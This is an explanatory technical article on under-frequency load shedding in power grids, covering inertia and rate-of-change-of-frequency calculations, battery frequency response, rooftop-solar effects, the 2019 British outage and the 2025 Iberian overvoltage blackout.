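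Because the relays do not communicate with one another, engineers coordinate them in advance. They divide the feeders into stages with successively lower set points, so that a small shortage disconnects only the first stage. SERC, the reliability organisation for the south-eastern United States, requires set points 0.2 to 0.5 Hz apart, with none below 58.4 Hz. It also requires at least six cycles, or 0.1 seconds, between frequency reaching the set point and the trip signal. A longer delay makes false trips less likely but lets frequency fall further.

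The North American design standard, NERC's *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding*, defines the shortage that a scheme must handle as

imbalance = (load − generation) / load

and sets the upper limit at 25%. In an area with 10,000 MW of load, that is a shortage of 2,500 MW. In simulation, frequency has to stay above 58.0 Hz for the first two seconds, then above a curve that reaches about 58.85 Hz after a minute, and above 59.3 Hz from then on. There are upper limits too, starting at 61.8 Hz, because a scheme that sheds too much load leaves a surplus of generation. Planners must repeat the simulations at least every five years for each part of the grid that they expect might split off. Shedding load also raises voltage, so the standard requires automatic switching of capacitors, reactors and lines where planners find it necessary.

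### How inertia sets the speed of the fall

The energy stored in a grid's rotating machines is E = ½Jω², where J is their combined moment of inertia and ω is their speed. When demand exceeds generation by ΔP, the machines make up the difference by slowing down:

ΔP = −dE/dt = −Jω × dω/dt

Because Jω equals 2E/ω and frequency is proportional to speed, the initial rate of change of frequency (RoCoF), as a rate of fall, is

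RoCoF = f₀ × ΔP / (2 × stored energy)

where f₀ is the normal frequency.

Suppose a 60 Hz grid loses 2.75 GW, the combined capacity of the two largest generators in Texas. With 504 gigawatt-seconds (GW·s) of stored energy, frequency starts to fall at 0.16 Hz per second and would reach 59.3 Hz, the first UFLS stage in Texas, after 4.3 seconds. With 265 GW·s, it starts to fall at 0.31 Hz per second and would reach that stage after 2.2 seconds. These estimates exclude governor response and the small drop in demand as motors slow down. Governors act within seconds, so the extra two seconds in the higher-energy case may determine whether customers lose power.

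Inertia also affects what happens once shedding starts. Take the area with 10,000 MW of load and 2,500 MW missing. Four stages, at 59.3, 59.0, 58.7 and 58.4 Hz, each disconnect 7% of the original load, and 0.2 seconds pass between frequency crossing a set point and the load going off. Again ignoring governors and load response, the results are:

| Stored energy | Initial RoCoF | Frequency when the first block goes off | Lowest frequency |
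|---|---|---|---|
| 40 GW·s | 1.9 Hz/s | 58.9 Hz | 58.3 Hz |
| 20 GW·s | 3.8 Hz/s | 58.6 Hz | 58.1 Hz |
| 10 GW·s | 7.5 Hz/s | 57.8 Hz | 57.4 Hz |

With 10 GW·s of inertia, frequency falls past all four set points before the first customers are disconnected, and it falls below the 58.0 Hz limit even though the scheme sheds enough load. An area with so little inertia would need faster relays or a faster response from its inverters.

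Low inertia can also make a scheme shed too much. With 40 GW·s of stored energy, a shortage of only 1,100 MW causes the scheme to shed two stages, or 1,400 MW. With 10 GW·s, frequency drops past the third set point before the first block is disconnected, so the scheme sheds three stages, or 2,100 MW. That leaves a surplus of 1,000 MW, and frequency climbs at 3 Hz per second until generators reduce their output.

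### Critical inertia in the three US interconnections

The continental United States has three large grids that run at separate frequencies: the Eastern and Western Interconnections and the Texas grid run by ERCOT. In August 2026, Dong, Sneha and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Inertia Estimation for the Three U.S. Interconnections*, estimated how little inertia each could have before a large loss of generation triggered the first UFLS stage. For each grid, they:

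1. took a full dynamic model and chose the largest credible loss, which in all three cases was two large generators at once;
2. replaced some synchronous generators with inverter plants that added little or no inertia, keeping generation equal to load;
3. simulated the loss and recorded the lowest frequency;
4. repeated this with more inverters;
5. interpolated to find where the lowest frequency just reached the first set point.

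The last column of the table applies the RoCoF formula to their figures.

| Grid | Simulated loss | First set point | Critical inertia | Inverter share at that point | Inverter share in 2024 | Initial RoCoF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern | 4,762 MW | 59.5 Hz | 387 GW·s | Above 90% | 16% | 0.37 Hz/s |
| Western | 2,740 MW | 59.5 Hz | 287–296 GW·s | 67–68% | 33% | 0.28 Hz/s |
| Texas | 2,750 MW | 59.3 Hz | 504 GW·s | About 20% | 44% | 0.16 Hz/s |

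If Texas only had to avoid the last of the model's three load-shedding stages, at 58.5 Hz, the critical inertia would be 265 GW·s and the inverter share would be about 58%.

A grid's critical inertia depends heavily on how quickly other sources can replace the lost power, so inertia alone does not explain the order of the three grids. At its critical inertia, Texas has the slowest initial fall in frequency and the lowest set point. Frequency would take 4.3 seconds to reach that set point, compared with about 1.8 seconds in the West and 1.4 in the East. The generators in the Texas model must therefore respond more slowly than in the other two, or with less power for the size of the loss.

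By this measure, Texas is already past the threshold, since Dong and colleagues put its total inertia at 443 GW·s, below the critical 504 GW·s. The inverter share can also be far above the 2024 figure of 44%, which comes from a federal survey of power plants. On 18 March 2026, renewable sources, almost all wind and solar, supplied a record 86.77% of the state's power, according to ERCOT's *System Operations Update* (2026).

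Running above 20% leads to load shedding only if two large generators also fail together. Texas can go so far beyond that figure mainly because it has two kinds of help that Dong and colleagues deliberately left out. The first is load response. Some large customers, which ERCOT calls Load Resources, have agreed to let relays disconnect them before frequency reaches the first UFLS stage, and ERCOT counted on them in its own 2018 study. The second is support from inverters, which can raise their output very quickly if they have power to spare.

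With this help included, ERCOT's threshold is much lower, at 100 GW·s, according to Lai, Hou and Wong's *Comparative Analysis on Inertia Estimation Algorithms (IEAs) in Providing Proper Frequency Response* (2026). At that level, losing 2.75 GW would make frequency fall at 0.83 Hz per second and reach 59.3 Hz in 0.85 seconds, so the help has to arrive almost at once. ERCOT's *Inertia* (2018) warned that a very high RoCoF might leave too little time for the help to arrive. ERCOT is now testing a tool that monitors inertia in real time (ERCOT, 2026).

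The 20% figure is therefore useful mainly as a sign of how much Texas already relies on contracted customers and batteries to keep a large loss of supply from triggering the UFLS relays. It is a poor guide to how many inverters the state can run.

### Fast frequency response from batteries

Fast frequency response is an automatic change in power within about a second, usually triggered by a device's own frequency measurement. Batteries suit it well because they have no turbine or boiler to ramp up and can deliver their full response in about half a second.

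If the Texas grid has 265 GW·s of stored kinetic energy and loses 2.75 GW of generation, frequency falls to 59.3 Hz, the first UFLS stage, in about 2.2 seconds. If batteries add 1.5 GW half a second after the loss, the fall takes about 4.3 seconds, roughly as long as it would with 504 GW·s and no batteries. If they add the full 2.75 GW, frequency stops falling at about 59.8 Hz, or at about 59.6 Hz with only 100 GW·s of kinetic energy. ERCOT counted 19,693 MW of storage in Texas in March 2026, about seven times the simulated loss.

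Field data also suggest that batteries help stabilize frequency. ESS News' *Batteries are stabilizing the Texas power grid* (2025) reports that NERC, in its review of 2024, found that batteries responded faster than conventional generators and made the dip in frequency shallower and shorter. They routinely covered more than 70% of needs during disturbances. Energy-Storage.news' *ERCOT incentivises grid-forming BESS with US$25 million programme* reports that NERC also found that the total capacity able to respond to a frequency event grew from 2021 to 2024 while the conventional part shrank. Batteries made up most of the difference.

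This protection depends on how batteries are dispatched. A battery cannot add power if it is empty or already discharging at full power, and Lai and colleagues note that batteries often lack enough charge when the grid needs them. Around noon, when solar output is high and few synchronous machines are running, many batteries are charging. A battery that switches from full charging to full discharging changes the power balance by twice its rating. In the evening, when batteries are selling power, they may have little left for an emergency. Dispatch software that optimizes only for energy will use that remaining capacity unless operators require a reserve.

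Energy storage and flexible loads can also respond to a fall in frequency. Tao and Gadh (2025), in *Service-Oriented Fast Frequency Response from Flexible Loads and Energy Storage*, propose dividing this response by time. Batteries and the backup power supplies of data centres would act in the first few hundred milliseconds. Data centres that can postpone computing work and fleets of electric vehicles would take over for the following seconds, which saves the batteries' energy. Each device would respond to its own frequency measurement, and a coordinator would need only occasional messages about which devices were available, so the scheme would not need a fast communication link during the disturbance.

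### Feeders that export power

When a UFLS relay opens a feeder breaker, the grid gains whatever was flowing down the feeder:

relief = customers' demand − local generation

Disconnecting a feeder with 10 MW of demand at night relieves the grid of 10 MW of load. If rooftop panels on the feeder produce 4 MW, the relief falls to 6 MW. If they produce 13 MW, the feeder is exporting 3 MW, and disconnecting it makes the generation shortage 3 MW worse. An ordinary UFLS relay measures only frequency, so it disconnects the feeder in all three cases.

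*AC Dynamics-aware Trajectory Optimization with Binary Enforcement for Adaptive UFLS Design* (Ali and Pandey, 2025) describes a sunny day in Vermont when the state's net load was only about 100 MW, small local generators provided nearly 80% of generation, and many feeders were exporting. A scheme sized for a winter evening would have had little load to shed, and some of its relays would have disconnected generation.

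The two effects of solar power tend to coincide on mild, sunny days. Dispatch shuts down many synchronous machines, so frequency falls faster after a loss of supply, and the UFLS feeders carry the least net load. The largest possible loss may be no smaller on these days, since it is often a large power station or a connection to a neighbouring grid.

South Australia faced this problem early. If the state loses its connection to the rest of the eastern Australian grid while importing power, it must suddenly balance supply and demand alone. *Separation leading to under-frequency in South Australia* (2023), by the Australian market operator AEMO, describes how rooftop solar is making the state's under-frequency load shedding scheme less effective. In October 2020, AEMO updated and expanded limits on imports over the Heywood interconnector to reduce the risk of a state-wide blackout after a separation.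 Dispatch therefore forgoes some imports to compensate for weaker load shedding.

In May 2021, AEMO and the local network company introduced dynamic arming, which automatically disarms a UFLS circuit when its power flow reverses, as AEMO's *Adapting and managing Under Frequency Load Shedding at times of low demand* reports. A relay that measures both current and voltage can determine the direction of flow itself, so dynamic arming need not depend on a control centre.

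Dynamic arming stops the scheme from making a shortage worse, but it does not add load to shed. If half the feeders are exporting, only the other half can usefully be shed. The amount of load available also depends on where the relay is. A 66 kV line may supply several feeders, and if their combined flow is outward, disarming the line also excludes feeders that are still drawing power. For Victoria, AEMO has studied arming at 66 kV, at 22 kV and at individual customers' smart meters. Smart meters would allow the most precise selection of load, but the scheme would rely on a very large number of devices responding within a fraction of a second.

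### Britain, 9 August 2019

The British blackout of 9 August 2019 shows what small generators can do to load shedding on a large grid. It began at 16:52:33, when lightning struck a 400 kV line north of London. Protection cleared the fault in 80 milliseconds, as it should. Ofgem's *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020), by the British energy regulator, gives this sequence:

| Time after the fault | What happened | Total generation lost |
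|---|---|---|
| Within about 1 second | About 150 MW of small generators tripped. The Hornsea 1 wind farm cut its output by 737 MW, and a 244 MW steam turbine at Little Barford power station shut down | More than 1,130 MW |
| Soon afterwards | Another 350–430 MW of small generators tripped because frequency was changing too fast | About 1,500 MW |
| 25 seconds | Reserves stopped the fall at 49.1 Hz, and frequency began to recover | |
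| About 1 minute | A 210 MW gas turbine at Little Barford shut down. As frequency reached 49 Hz, the grid lost a further 200 MW, probably from small generators | At least 1,990 MW |
| Shortly after that | Frequency fell below 48.8 Hz, and the first UFLS stage disconnected 892 MW | |
| Within 5 minutes | Frequency returned to 50 Hz | |

The system operator had told Ofgem that it held enough reserve for a loss of 1,000 MW. Many small generators made the shortage worse when their loss-of-mains protection disconnected them. This protection is meant to stop a generator from feeding a section of network that has separated from the grid. One type responds to a sudden shift in the voltage waveform, which the lightning fault produced. The other responds to RoCoF, and on some older generators its limit was only 0.125 Hz per second. By the formula, losing 1,130 MW from a 50 Hz grid exceeds that limit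 whenever stored energy is below 226 GW·s, so lower inertia had made a local safety setting a risk to the national supply.

The UFLS relays worked. Frequency climbed back above 48.8 Hz within 200 milliseconds, and distribution companies restored all 1.15 million customers within 45 minutes. However, disconnecting 892 MW relieved the transmission grid of only 350 MW, or 39%. Ofgem inferred that about 550 MW of additional small generation was lost at the same moment and said the reasons needed to be better understood. An interim report to the government, *GB Power System* (2019), puts the figure at about 600 MW and leaves open whether the shedding or some other mechanism disconnected it.

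Exporting feeders may be only part of the explanation. Ofgem describes the 892 MW as net demand, which should already allow for generation on the disconnected feeders. If that is right, most of the missing generation must have tripped elsewhere. Nobody could check this against measurements because neither the system operator nor the distribution companies monitored small generators in real time. Ofgem estimated that 1,300 to 1,500 MW of small generation disconnected over the whole event, according to Current±'s *Blackout investigation*.

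The relays disconnected customers automatically, but restoring supply depended on the control centre. Two distribution companies reconnected customers before the system operator told them to, which Ofgem said could have jeopardised the recovery. Because of the feeders chosen for the first stage, two hospitals and Newcastle airport lost grid supply, though all three had backup power.

The problem appears to extend beyond Britain. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) describes an international trend over the past five years of UFLS disconnecting less load than expected during major events. The explanations include changes in how customers use power, growth in small generators, and those generators disconnecting when frequency changes quickly. EPRI lists no events or measured shortfalls, so it is hard to judge how large or widespread the problem is.

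Many operators used to check the amount of load their schemes could shed once a year or less, mainly for hours of peak demand. Some now show the available amount in the control room. This seems worthwhile even where the relays stay the same, because operators who know the scheme is weak can hold more reserve or limit a large import. The relays do not depend on the display, so they would keep working if the computer failed.

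### Three ways to choose what to shed

#### Fixed settings

A conventional scheme keeps the same feeders, set points and delays until engineers revise them. Each relay needs only a voltage measurement, a battery and a working breaker, so it can act on its own during a disturbance. But its fixed settings depend on old assumptions about load, inertia and the direction of power flow. More frequent studies, and local logic that blocks tripping when a feeder's flow reverses, would correct some of these assumptions without adding communication links.

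#### RoCoF-based settings

A relay can also use RoCoF to respond sooner. In the simplest version, a steep fall makes it trip earlier than it otherwise would, and EPRI notes that some regions, particularly small islands, do this. More ambitious schemes turn the formula around to estimate the size of the shortage:

ΔP = 2 × stored energy × RoCoF / f₀

They can then shed about the right amount in one step, but only if the assumed inertia is close to the actual inertia. If a scheme uses 504 GW·s when the grid has only 265, it estimates a 2.75 GW loss as 5.2 GW and sheds nearly twice as much load as it should.

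RoCoF is also harder to measure than frequency. According to Lai and colleagues, an accurate reading takes at least 2.5 cycles, about 42 milliseconds at 60 Hz. Small errors in frequency become large errors in its rate of change. Frequency can also fall faster in some places than in others. California's grid operator recorded a regional RoCoF of 0.422 Hz per second, six times the average for the whole interconnection. A relay there that used its local reading as the average would have overestimated the shortage sixfold.

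Better estimates of inertia would help, but they take time. Lai and colleagues simulated a grid whose inertia changed in steps and compared several ways of filtering the measurements. Estimates averaged over 200 seconds came within about 1% of the true value but did not follow the changes well. Such methods are better suited to a control room that updates its inertia figure every few minutes than to a relay that has to act in a fraction of a second.

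A central controller can avoid part of this problem by measuring the lost generation directly. *A Utility Transmission System RAS That Uses Systemwide Measurements* (Talfat, Esparza and colleagues, 2024) describes a remedial action scheme with a target of 300 milliseconds, added in Qatar because the existing UFLS scheme was too slow to keep the country connected to its neighbours. The new scheme can act that fast only if its communication network works during the disturbance.

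#### Settings re-optimised every hour

Ali and Pandey propose recalculating the relay settings at regular intervals, such as every hour. Their software starts from the grid's present operating point and excludes any location exporting power. It then simulates the loss of 25% of generation and searches for the least load shedding that keeps frequency within limits. The simulation includes generators, governors, voltages and how load changes with voltage.

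The calculation divides the load at each location into blocks of 20% residential, 20% commercial and 60% critical load. The blocks at each location must disconnect in that order, at least 0.3 seconds apart. Once the software has found the best sequence, it uses the frequency at which each block disconnected as the relay's new set point.

On a 23-bus test grid with six synchronous generators, the method shed the first block at all seven loads, with set points between 59.45 and 59.49 Hz. Three of the loads also shed their second block at about 59.26 Hz, and none shed the third. Ali and Pandey repeated the test with inverters replacing three and then five of the six generators. Frequency fell faster and further, but the method still stopped the fall. On a 500-bus grid, the method shed no load at the exporting locations.

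Ali and Pandey used peak load for the test grids, although schemes are most likely to fall short on sunny days with little net load. Each calculation covers a single disturbance, and the resulting set points differ by as little as 0.01 Hz, so a different disturbance might call for different settings. A set point of 59.49 Hz is much higher than the 59.3 Hz used in Texas and might disconnect customers in an event that governors could have handled. The simulations of the larger grids used half-second time steps, which are longer than a typical relay and breaker take to operate.

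Under this proposal, each relay would still measure frequency and trip by itself. If the communication network failed during a disturbance, the relay would use the last settings it had received. However, every update to those settings would depend on the control centre's measurements, its model of the grid and a communication link to the substation.

A mistake in any of these could affect the whole scheme at once. If the data showed an exporting feeder as a large load, the software might choose to shed it. If updates stopped at noon, relays could still have their midday settings at the evening peak, excluding feeders that were no longer exporting. When FirstEnergy's control-room alarms failed in August 2003, its relays kept their settings. If relays depended on hourly updates, a similar failure could leave hundreds of them with outdated settings, and operators might not notice until frequency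 fell.

Fixed schemes have a comparable weakness, since their settings may be years out of date. The hourly method would be easier to trust if it chose among groups of settings that engineers had already studied, and if each relay checked the direction of flow itself. Relays could also return to a fixed default when an update failed to arrive. The default would shed load less accurately, as existing schemes do, but it would not depend on the control centre.

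## Voltage trips and the Iberian blackout of April 2025

Load shedding can save a grid only if enough power plants stay connected while it works. But plants have their own relays, which disconnect them when voltage or frequency leaves a set range. On 28 April 2025, overvoltage relays in Spain disconnected one group of solar and wind plants after another, and each disconnection raised the voltage at the plants that remained. Automatic load shedding operated but did not stop the collapse, and more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal lost power.

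### Trip settings at power plants

A plant's voltage and frequency relays protect its equipment. High voltage can destroy an inverter's transistors. A steam turbine's long blades can vibrate and crack if it runs too far from its normal speed, so steam plants disconnect when frequency stays too low or too high. Inverters have no blades to protect, so their frequency settings often reflect a rule or a manufacturer's default more than a physical limit.

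An overvoltage relay starts a timer when voltage reaches its pickup setting and trips after a set delay, though some relays have no delay. The timer stops only if voltage first falls below a reset level, which may be lower than the pickup. Suppose a relay on a 220 kV network has a pickup of 242 kV (1.10 per unit), a delay of one second and a reset level at 98% of the pickup, or 237 kV. If voltage jumps to 243 kV and settles at 239 kV, the relay still trips because voltage has fallen below the pickup but not below the reset level.

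Where a relay measures voltage also matters. Many Spanish solar and wind plants share a collector substation, which gathers their output at 220 kV and passes it through a transformer to the 400 kV grid. The transformer's tap changer adjusts the voltage ratio in steps, usually waiting 10 to 60 seconds before the first one, according to EPRI. If voltage on the 400 kV side rises before the tap changer can respond, voltage on the 220 kV side can become too high while the grid side is still within limits. A third party often owns the substation, and its relay can disconnect plants whose own relays have not operated.

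Such a trip may save a transformer, but the grid loses the plants' real power, which lowers frequency. If the plants were absorbing reactive power, the grid loses that absorption too, and voltage rises nearby. Operators plan for the loss of one large plant under the N-1 rule. The danger comes when many plants with similar settings experience the same disturbance.

### Ride-through rules

Ride-through rules require plants to stay connected during brief disturbances. PRC-029, the North American standard for inverter plants, requires them, for example, to stay connected for one second when voltage exceeds 1.10 per unit. FERC approved the standard in July 2025, with obligations that phase in and exemptions for some existing plants whose hardware cannot comply. The standard applies to voltage on the grid side of the plant's main transformer. *The Race between Protection and Control* (Albustami,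 Almassalkhi and Taha, 2026) points out that a relay on the plant side can reach its pickup while the grid-side voltage is still in the range where the plant must stay connected.

Events such as the Blue Cut fire led NERC to write the standard. On 16 August 2016, the wildfire caused faults on high-voltage lines in southern California. Relays cleared the faults normally, but the grid lost nearly 1,200 MW of solar power after one fault. NERC found that about 700 MW had tripped because inverters wrongly calculated a frequency below 57 Hz from the distorted voltage waveform and disconnected without delay. The grid's actual frequency stayed close to 60 Hz. Most of the other inverters stopped injecting current because voltage was low.

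Customers' equipment can disconnect in the same way. In July 2024, about 1,500 MW of data-centre load in Virginia left the grid after a line fault. The line reclosed onto the fault several times, causing six voltage dips in less than 90 seconds. NERC found that some data centres' backup systems switched to their own supply after three dips within a minute and stayed there until staff switched them back. Frequency and voltage rose, and operators had to disconnect capacitors to lower the voltage. PRC-029 would not have prevented this, because it covers generators.

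### Reactive power on a lightly loaded line

Bialek (2026) explains in *Iberian blackout* that a transmission line both produces and absorbs reactive power. The amount it produces depends on voltage and is nearly constant, while the amount it absorbs grows with the square of the current. A line that carries little current therefore produces more reactive power than it absorbs, and the surplus pushes voltage up.

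For a three-phase line,

net reactive power produced = Qc − 3I²X

where Qc is the reactive power that the energised line produces, I is the current and X is the reactance of each phase. Suppose a 400 kV line has a reactance of 60 ohms and produces 120 MVAr (megavolt-amperes reactive, the unit of reactive power).

| Real power carried | Reactive power absorbed | Net effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 MW | 375 MVAr | Absorbs 255 MVAr |
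| 750 MW | 211 MVAr | Absorbs 91 MVAr |
| 500 MW | 94 MVAr | Produces 26 MVAr |
| 250 MW | 23 MVAr | Produces 97 MVAr |

Halving the flow from 1,000 to 500 MW leaves the grid with 281 MVAr more reactive power. Voltage will rise unless something else absorbs the surplus.

A power plant can absorb reactive power, but much depends on its control mode. In voltage control, the plant absorbs more as voltage rises. At a fixed power factor, it absorbs a constant fraction of its real power, whatever the voltage:

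reactive power absorbed = real power × tan(arccos(power factor))

A plant running at a fixed power factor of 0.98 absorbs 0.203 MVAr of reactive power for every megawatt it generates. If it reduces its output, it absorbs less, even when voltage is already too high.

### Spain on the morning of 28 April

The day was mild and sunny, and Spain was exporting about 5 GW. Rouco (2026) reports in *The blackout of the Iberian Peninsula on April 28, 2025* that at 9:00, about 35% of the length of the 400 kV network in the centre and south was out of service. Operators had opened most of those lines to keep voltage down.

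Larger voltage swings began at about 10:30. Between 11:04 and 11:09, voltage rose by about 30 kV at some substations, and two transformers that supply the railway tripped on their 55 kV side. The voltage on the transmission side was still within its limits. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish transmission operator, inferred that the owner had not adjusted the transformers' taps quickly enough.

Two oscillations followed, in which power and frequency swung back and forth. The first, at 0.63 Hz, lasted from 12:03 to 12:08, and Bialek attributes it to malfunctioning controls at a solar plant. The second, at about 0.2 Hz, lasted from 12:19 to 12:22 and was a known pattern in which Iberia swings against eastern Europe.

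Operators damped the oscillations by reconnecting ten or eleven 400 kV lines and reducing exports to France, partly by cutting solar output in the south. They also disconnected some shunt reactors (coils that absorb reactive power) because voltage had dipped during the oscillations. All these steps tended to raise voltage, since the reconnected lines produced reactive power, the solar plants and disconnected reactors absorbed less of it, and the other lines carried less current. By 12:32 the oscillations had subsided and voltage was still below 420 kV.

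### The collapse, second by second

ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, convened a panel of 49 members from grid operators and regulators to investigate. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) presents its main findings, and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* summarises the full report. The final minute and a half went as follows:

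| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | Large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW. Smaller wind and solar units lost another 208 MW, and net demand on distribution grids rose by 317 MW, partly because rooftop solar tripped |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada tripped on overvoltage and disconnected 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Two substations near Badajoz lost 727 MW of solar generation |
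| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Another 928 MW of wind and solar tripped in five provinces, and voltage passed 435 kV |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency was falling, Spain and Portugal began to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe, and load shedding started |
| 12:33:21 | Out-of-step relays opened the alternating-current lines to France. The link to Morocco had already tripped on low frequency |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stopped exporting |
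| 12:33:29 | The blackout was complete |

The three large trips add up to 2,010 MW. With the 525 MW of smaller losses and extra net demand in the first row, the total matches the panel's figure of 2.5 GW.

*The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) estimates that the 500 MW reduction at the start removed about 100 MVAr of absorption. The Granada trip removed 165 MVAr more. Voltage on the 400 kV side of the transformer was only 417.9 kV at the time, and EPRI thinks a fast rise there had most likely caused an overvoltage on the 220 kV side. For example, if the tap changer had last settled at a ratio that gave 230 kV when the grid was at 390 kV, the same ratio would give 246 kV at 417.9 kV, just above the 245 kV upper limit of Spain's 220 kV network.

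Voltage was much higher by the second trip. ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), a presentation of the panel's earlier factual findings, gives the last reading near Badajoz as 434.0 kV on the plants' connection and about 430 kV at the substation's busbars. Some of the third group also tripped on overvoltage, but at that stage of the investigation the panel did not know why most of the group had tripped, as Modern Power Systems reported.

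The loss of generation also left Iberia short of real power. Iberia lost synchronism with the rest of Europe, and its frequency kept falling, to 48 Hz, according to Carbon Brief. The direct-current link to France worsened the shortage for a few seconds. Operators had set the link to constant power to damp the oscillations, so it kept exporting after the other lines to France had opened.

Low inertia did not cause the blackout. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (UK Energy Research Centre, 2026) quotes the panel's finding that even much higher inertia would not have prevented the loss of synchronism. Inertia does not absorb reactive power. Rouco finds that inertia was low in the south, at 1.3 seconds against a recommended 2, although it was 2.31 seconds across mainland Spain. A gas plant in the south would have added inertia, but its voltage control would have mattered more.

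Voltage stayed above 1.1 per unit for 16 seconds, according to a section of the final report reproduced in the blog post *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026). The European incident classification scale counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds. By that measure, Spain had none, although this was the first blackout on the continental grid caused by an overvoltage cascade.

### Allowed voltage and trip voltage

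Most of continental Europe runs its 400 kV grids between 380 and 420 kV, but Spain allowed up to 435 kV. EPRI understands that the Spanish regulator permitted continuous operation at that level, while ENTSO-E notes that such values "may occur on occasion". Spanish rules required plants to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service. This left a margin of zero or 5 kV between the highest permitted grid voltage and the lowest permitted trip voltage. A 420 kV operating limit would have left 15 to 20 kV.

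Many relays did not meet even these requirements. According to Digital Substation, the panel found that at least ten trips broke the applicable rules. Some plants' pickup settings were too low, and some plants tripped instantly on a voltage measured away from the connection point.

Correct settings would have kept some plants connected for longer, but they may not have been enough to prevent the cascade, because the grid near Badajoz was within about 1 kV of the lower limit before the second trip. There is firmer support for larger reserves of reactive power, which the panel's simulations show could have prevented the cascade.

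### Why voltage control fell short

Spanish rules required renewable plants to run at a fixed power factor. EPRI says almost all grids with large shares of renewables ended this practice ten to twenty years ago. UKERC notes that the plants could have controlled voltage, but nobody required them to. The grid operator had identified the problem and was waiting for regulatory approval to change the rules. Portugal did require renewable plants to help control voltage, and none of its generators disconnected before 12:33:18.

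That left conventional power stations as the main source of fast voltage control. Only ten or eleven large ones were running, the fewest of any day that year. Red Eléctrica had found an overnight replacement for a unit in Andalusia that became unavailable the evening before, but decided in the morning that it did not need one for the rest of the day.

Several running stations absorbed less reactive power than the operator expected. The Spanish rule counted a station as compliant if it met its target in 75% of the five-minute samples in each hour. It did not specify how quickly a station had to respond, and there was no financial penalty for falling short.

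Shunt reactors could have absorbed more reactive power, but at 12:32 only about 58% of their capacity was connected. Operators switched them by hand and had no time to connect the rest. Albustami, Almassalkhi and Taha cite the panel's conclusion that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds. Automatic switching is common elsewhere. According to EPRI, local controllers operate about half of such equipment in France. During a seven-second fault in Sweden in 2022, automatic controls switched 35 reactive-power devices in quick succession and helped prevent a collapse.

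### Why shedding load could raise voltage

At 12:33:19 the grid had too little real power and too much reactive power. UFLS addresses only the shortage of real power. Disconnecting customers also disconnects their motors and transformers, which absorb reactive power, and reduces the current on the lines that supply those customers.

Take the 400 kV line from the earlier example, carrying 750 MW. Suppose UFLS relays disconnect 250 MW of demand at its far end, along with 50 MVAr of reactive demand. The line now carries 500 MW, so its own absorption falls from 211 to 94 MVAr. The change in the reactive balance is

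50 + (211 − 94) = 167 MVAr

which is about the same as the loss of absorption in the Granada trip. If nothing else responds, voltage rises and more plants may trip, which lowers frequency further and sheds more load.

The size of the effect depends on where the customers are. Disconnecting demand beside a power station may increase the flow on lines leading away from it, and a district with long underground cables may produce more reactive power than it absorbs. In Spain, the lines to France were also about to open, and their opening changed flows across the network. Bialek includes load shedding in the chain that drove voltage up. EPRI concludes more cautiously that shedding "may have exacerbated" the overvoltage. Albustami and Taha cite the panel's finding that overvoltages were widespread before and during the shedding, so shedding did not start the problem.

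UFLS worked as designed, at least on the transmission grid, where the panel could check it. Leaving the customers connected would not have saved the grid either, because frequency would have fallen faster until more generators tripped. EPRI points out that disconnecting power plants does not solve an overvoltage, since it also tends to raise voltage. Connecting reactors helps, as does ordering plants and batteries to absorb reactive power. EPRI also suggests switching batteries to full charging, but that would deepen the shortage of real power when frequency is already falling.

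### Competing accounts

Red Eléctrica's *The SO presents its report* (2025) puts most of the responsibility on power plants. The operator argues that the disconnections that started the collapse were incorrect because grid voltage was still within the range in which plants should stay connected. It also says that conventional stations failed to absorb the reactive power that the rules required. According to the operator, its own reactors and capacitors worked correctly but could not replace the missing fast voltage control, and the combined failures went far beyond what the N-1 rule requires the grid to withstand. The operator had too little information to judge load shedding on the distribution networks.

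EPRI's review puts more weight on how the operator ran the grid. Iberdrola and Endesa, power companies with an interest in the outcome, sponsored the review and supplied much of its data. EPRI wrote it before the panel published its final report. EPRI describes overvoltage as a persistent problem in Spain. On 22 April, six days before the blackout, voltage in the south-west rose by about 20 kV in less than two minutes, exceeded 440 kV in places and disconnected some grid users.

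On the morning of the blackout, operators manually switched equipment more than a hundred times in ways that affected voltage. EPRI questions why they did not start hydroelectric plants, which can respond quickly and control voltage. In recordings supplied by Endesa, operators discussed the shortage of voltage-controlling plants in the south and mentioned the market's merit order, which ranks plants by price, as an obstacle to getting more. It is unclear from the recordings whether the operators thought they had authority to override the merit order.

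Rouco's study, which the same two companies commissioned, estimates how much renewable generation could have disconnected before voltage rose uncontrollably. At the Carmona substation near Seville, the margin was 1,268 MW. With the power stations that ran on 30 April, including five gas plants in Andalusia, it would have been 2,758 MW. Reversing the line and reactor switching that operators did between 12:00 and 12:30 would have raised the margin to 2,964 MW.

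Rouco counts 1,635 MW in the three large trips and the panel counts 2.5 GW, but either improved margin would have covered the larger figure too. The case for the extra gas plants is stronger than the case against reconnecting the lines, because operators reconnected them to damp oscillations, and a voltage calculation cannot show what would have happened if the oscillations had continued.

These accounts differ more on who was responsible than on the physics. The panel attributed the blackout to many interacting factors and did not assign liability. In April 2026 the Spanish regulator, CNMC, opened proceedings over alleged "very serious" infringements by the grid operator and "serious" ones by power companies.

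None of these accounts attributes the blackout to AI dispatch, and the panel's summary of root causes does not include faulty dispatch software. EPRI notes that the public reports did not document which decision-support tools the control room had or how they performed.

Dispatch still mattered because it determined which plants were running and how fast their output changed. Some renewable plants cut output quickly when prices turned negative, and Spain had no uniform limit on how fast they could do this. Spain's intraday market had also moved to 15-minute trading intervals in March 2025. A cost-minimising dispatch program would tend to produce the same pattern unless its constraints required enough voltage control in each region.

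### Absorbing reactive power before relays trip

The panel recommended that plants control voltage wherever possible, that operators automate shunt reactors, and that Spain keep its 400 kV grid below 420 kV. It also called for checks of relay settings and for defence plans that respond to fast voltage changes. The recommendations are voluntary, though Spain has begun authorising renewable plants to control voltage. Balkan Green Energy News reports that a separate ENTSO-E investigation found that overvoltage also caused a blackout in North Macedonia in May 2025.

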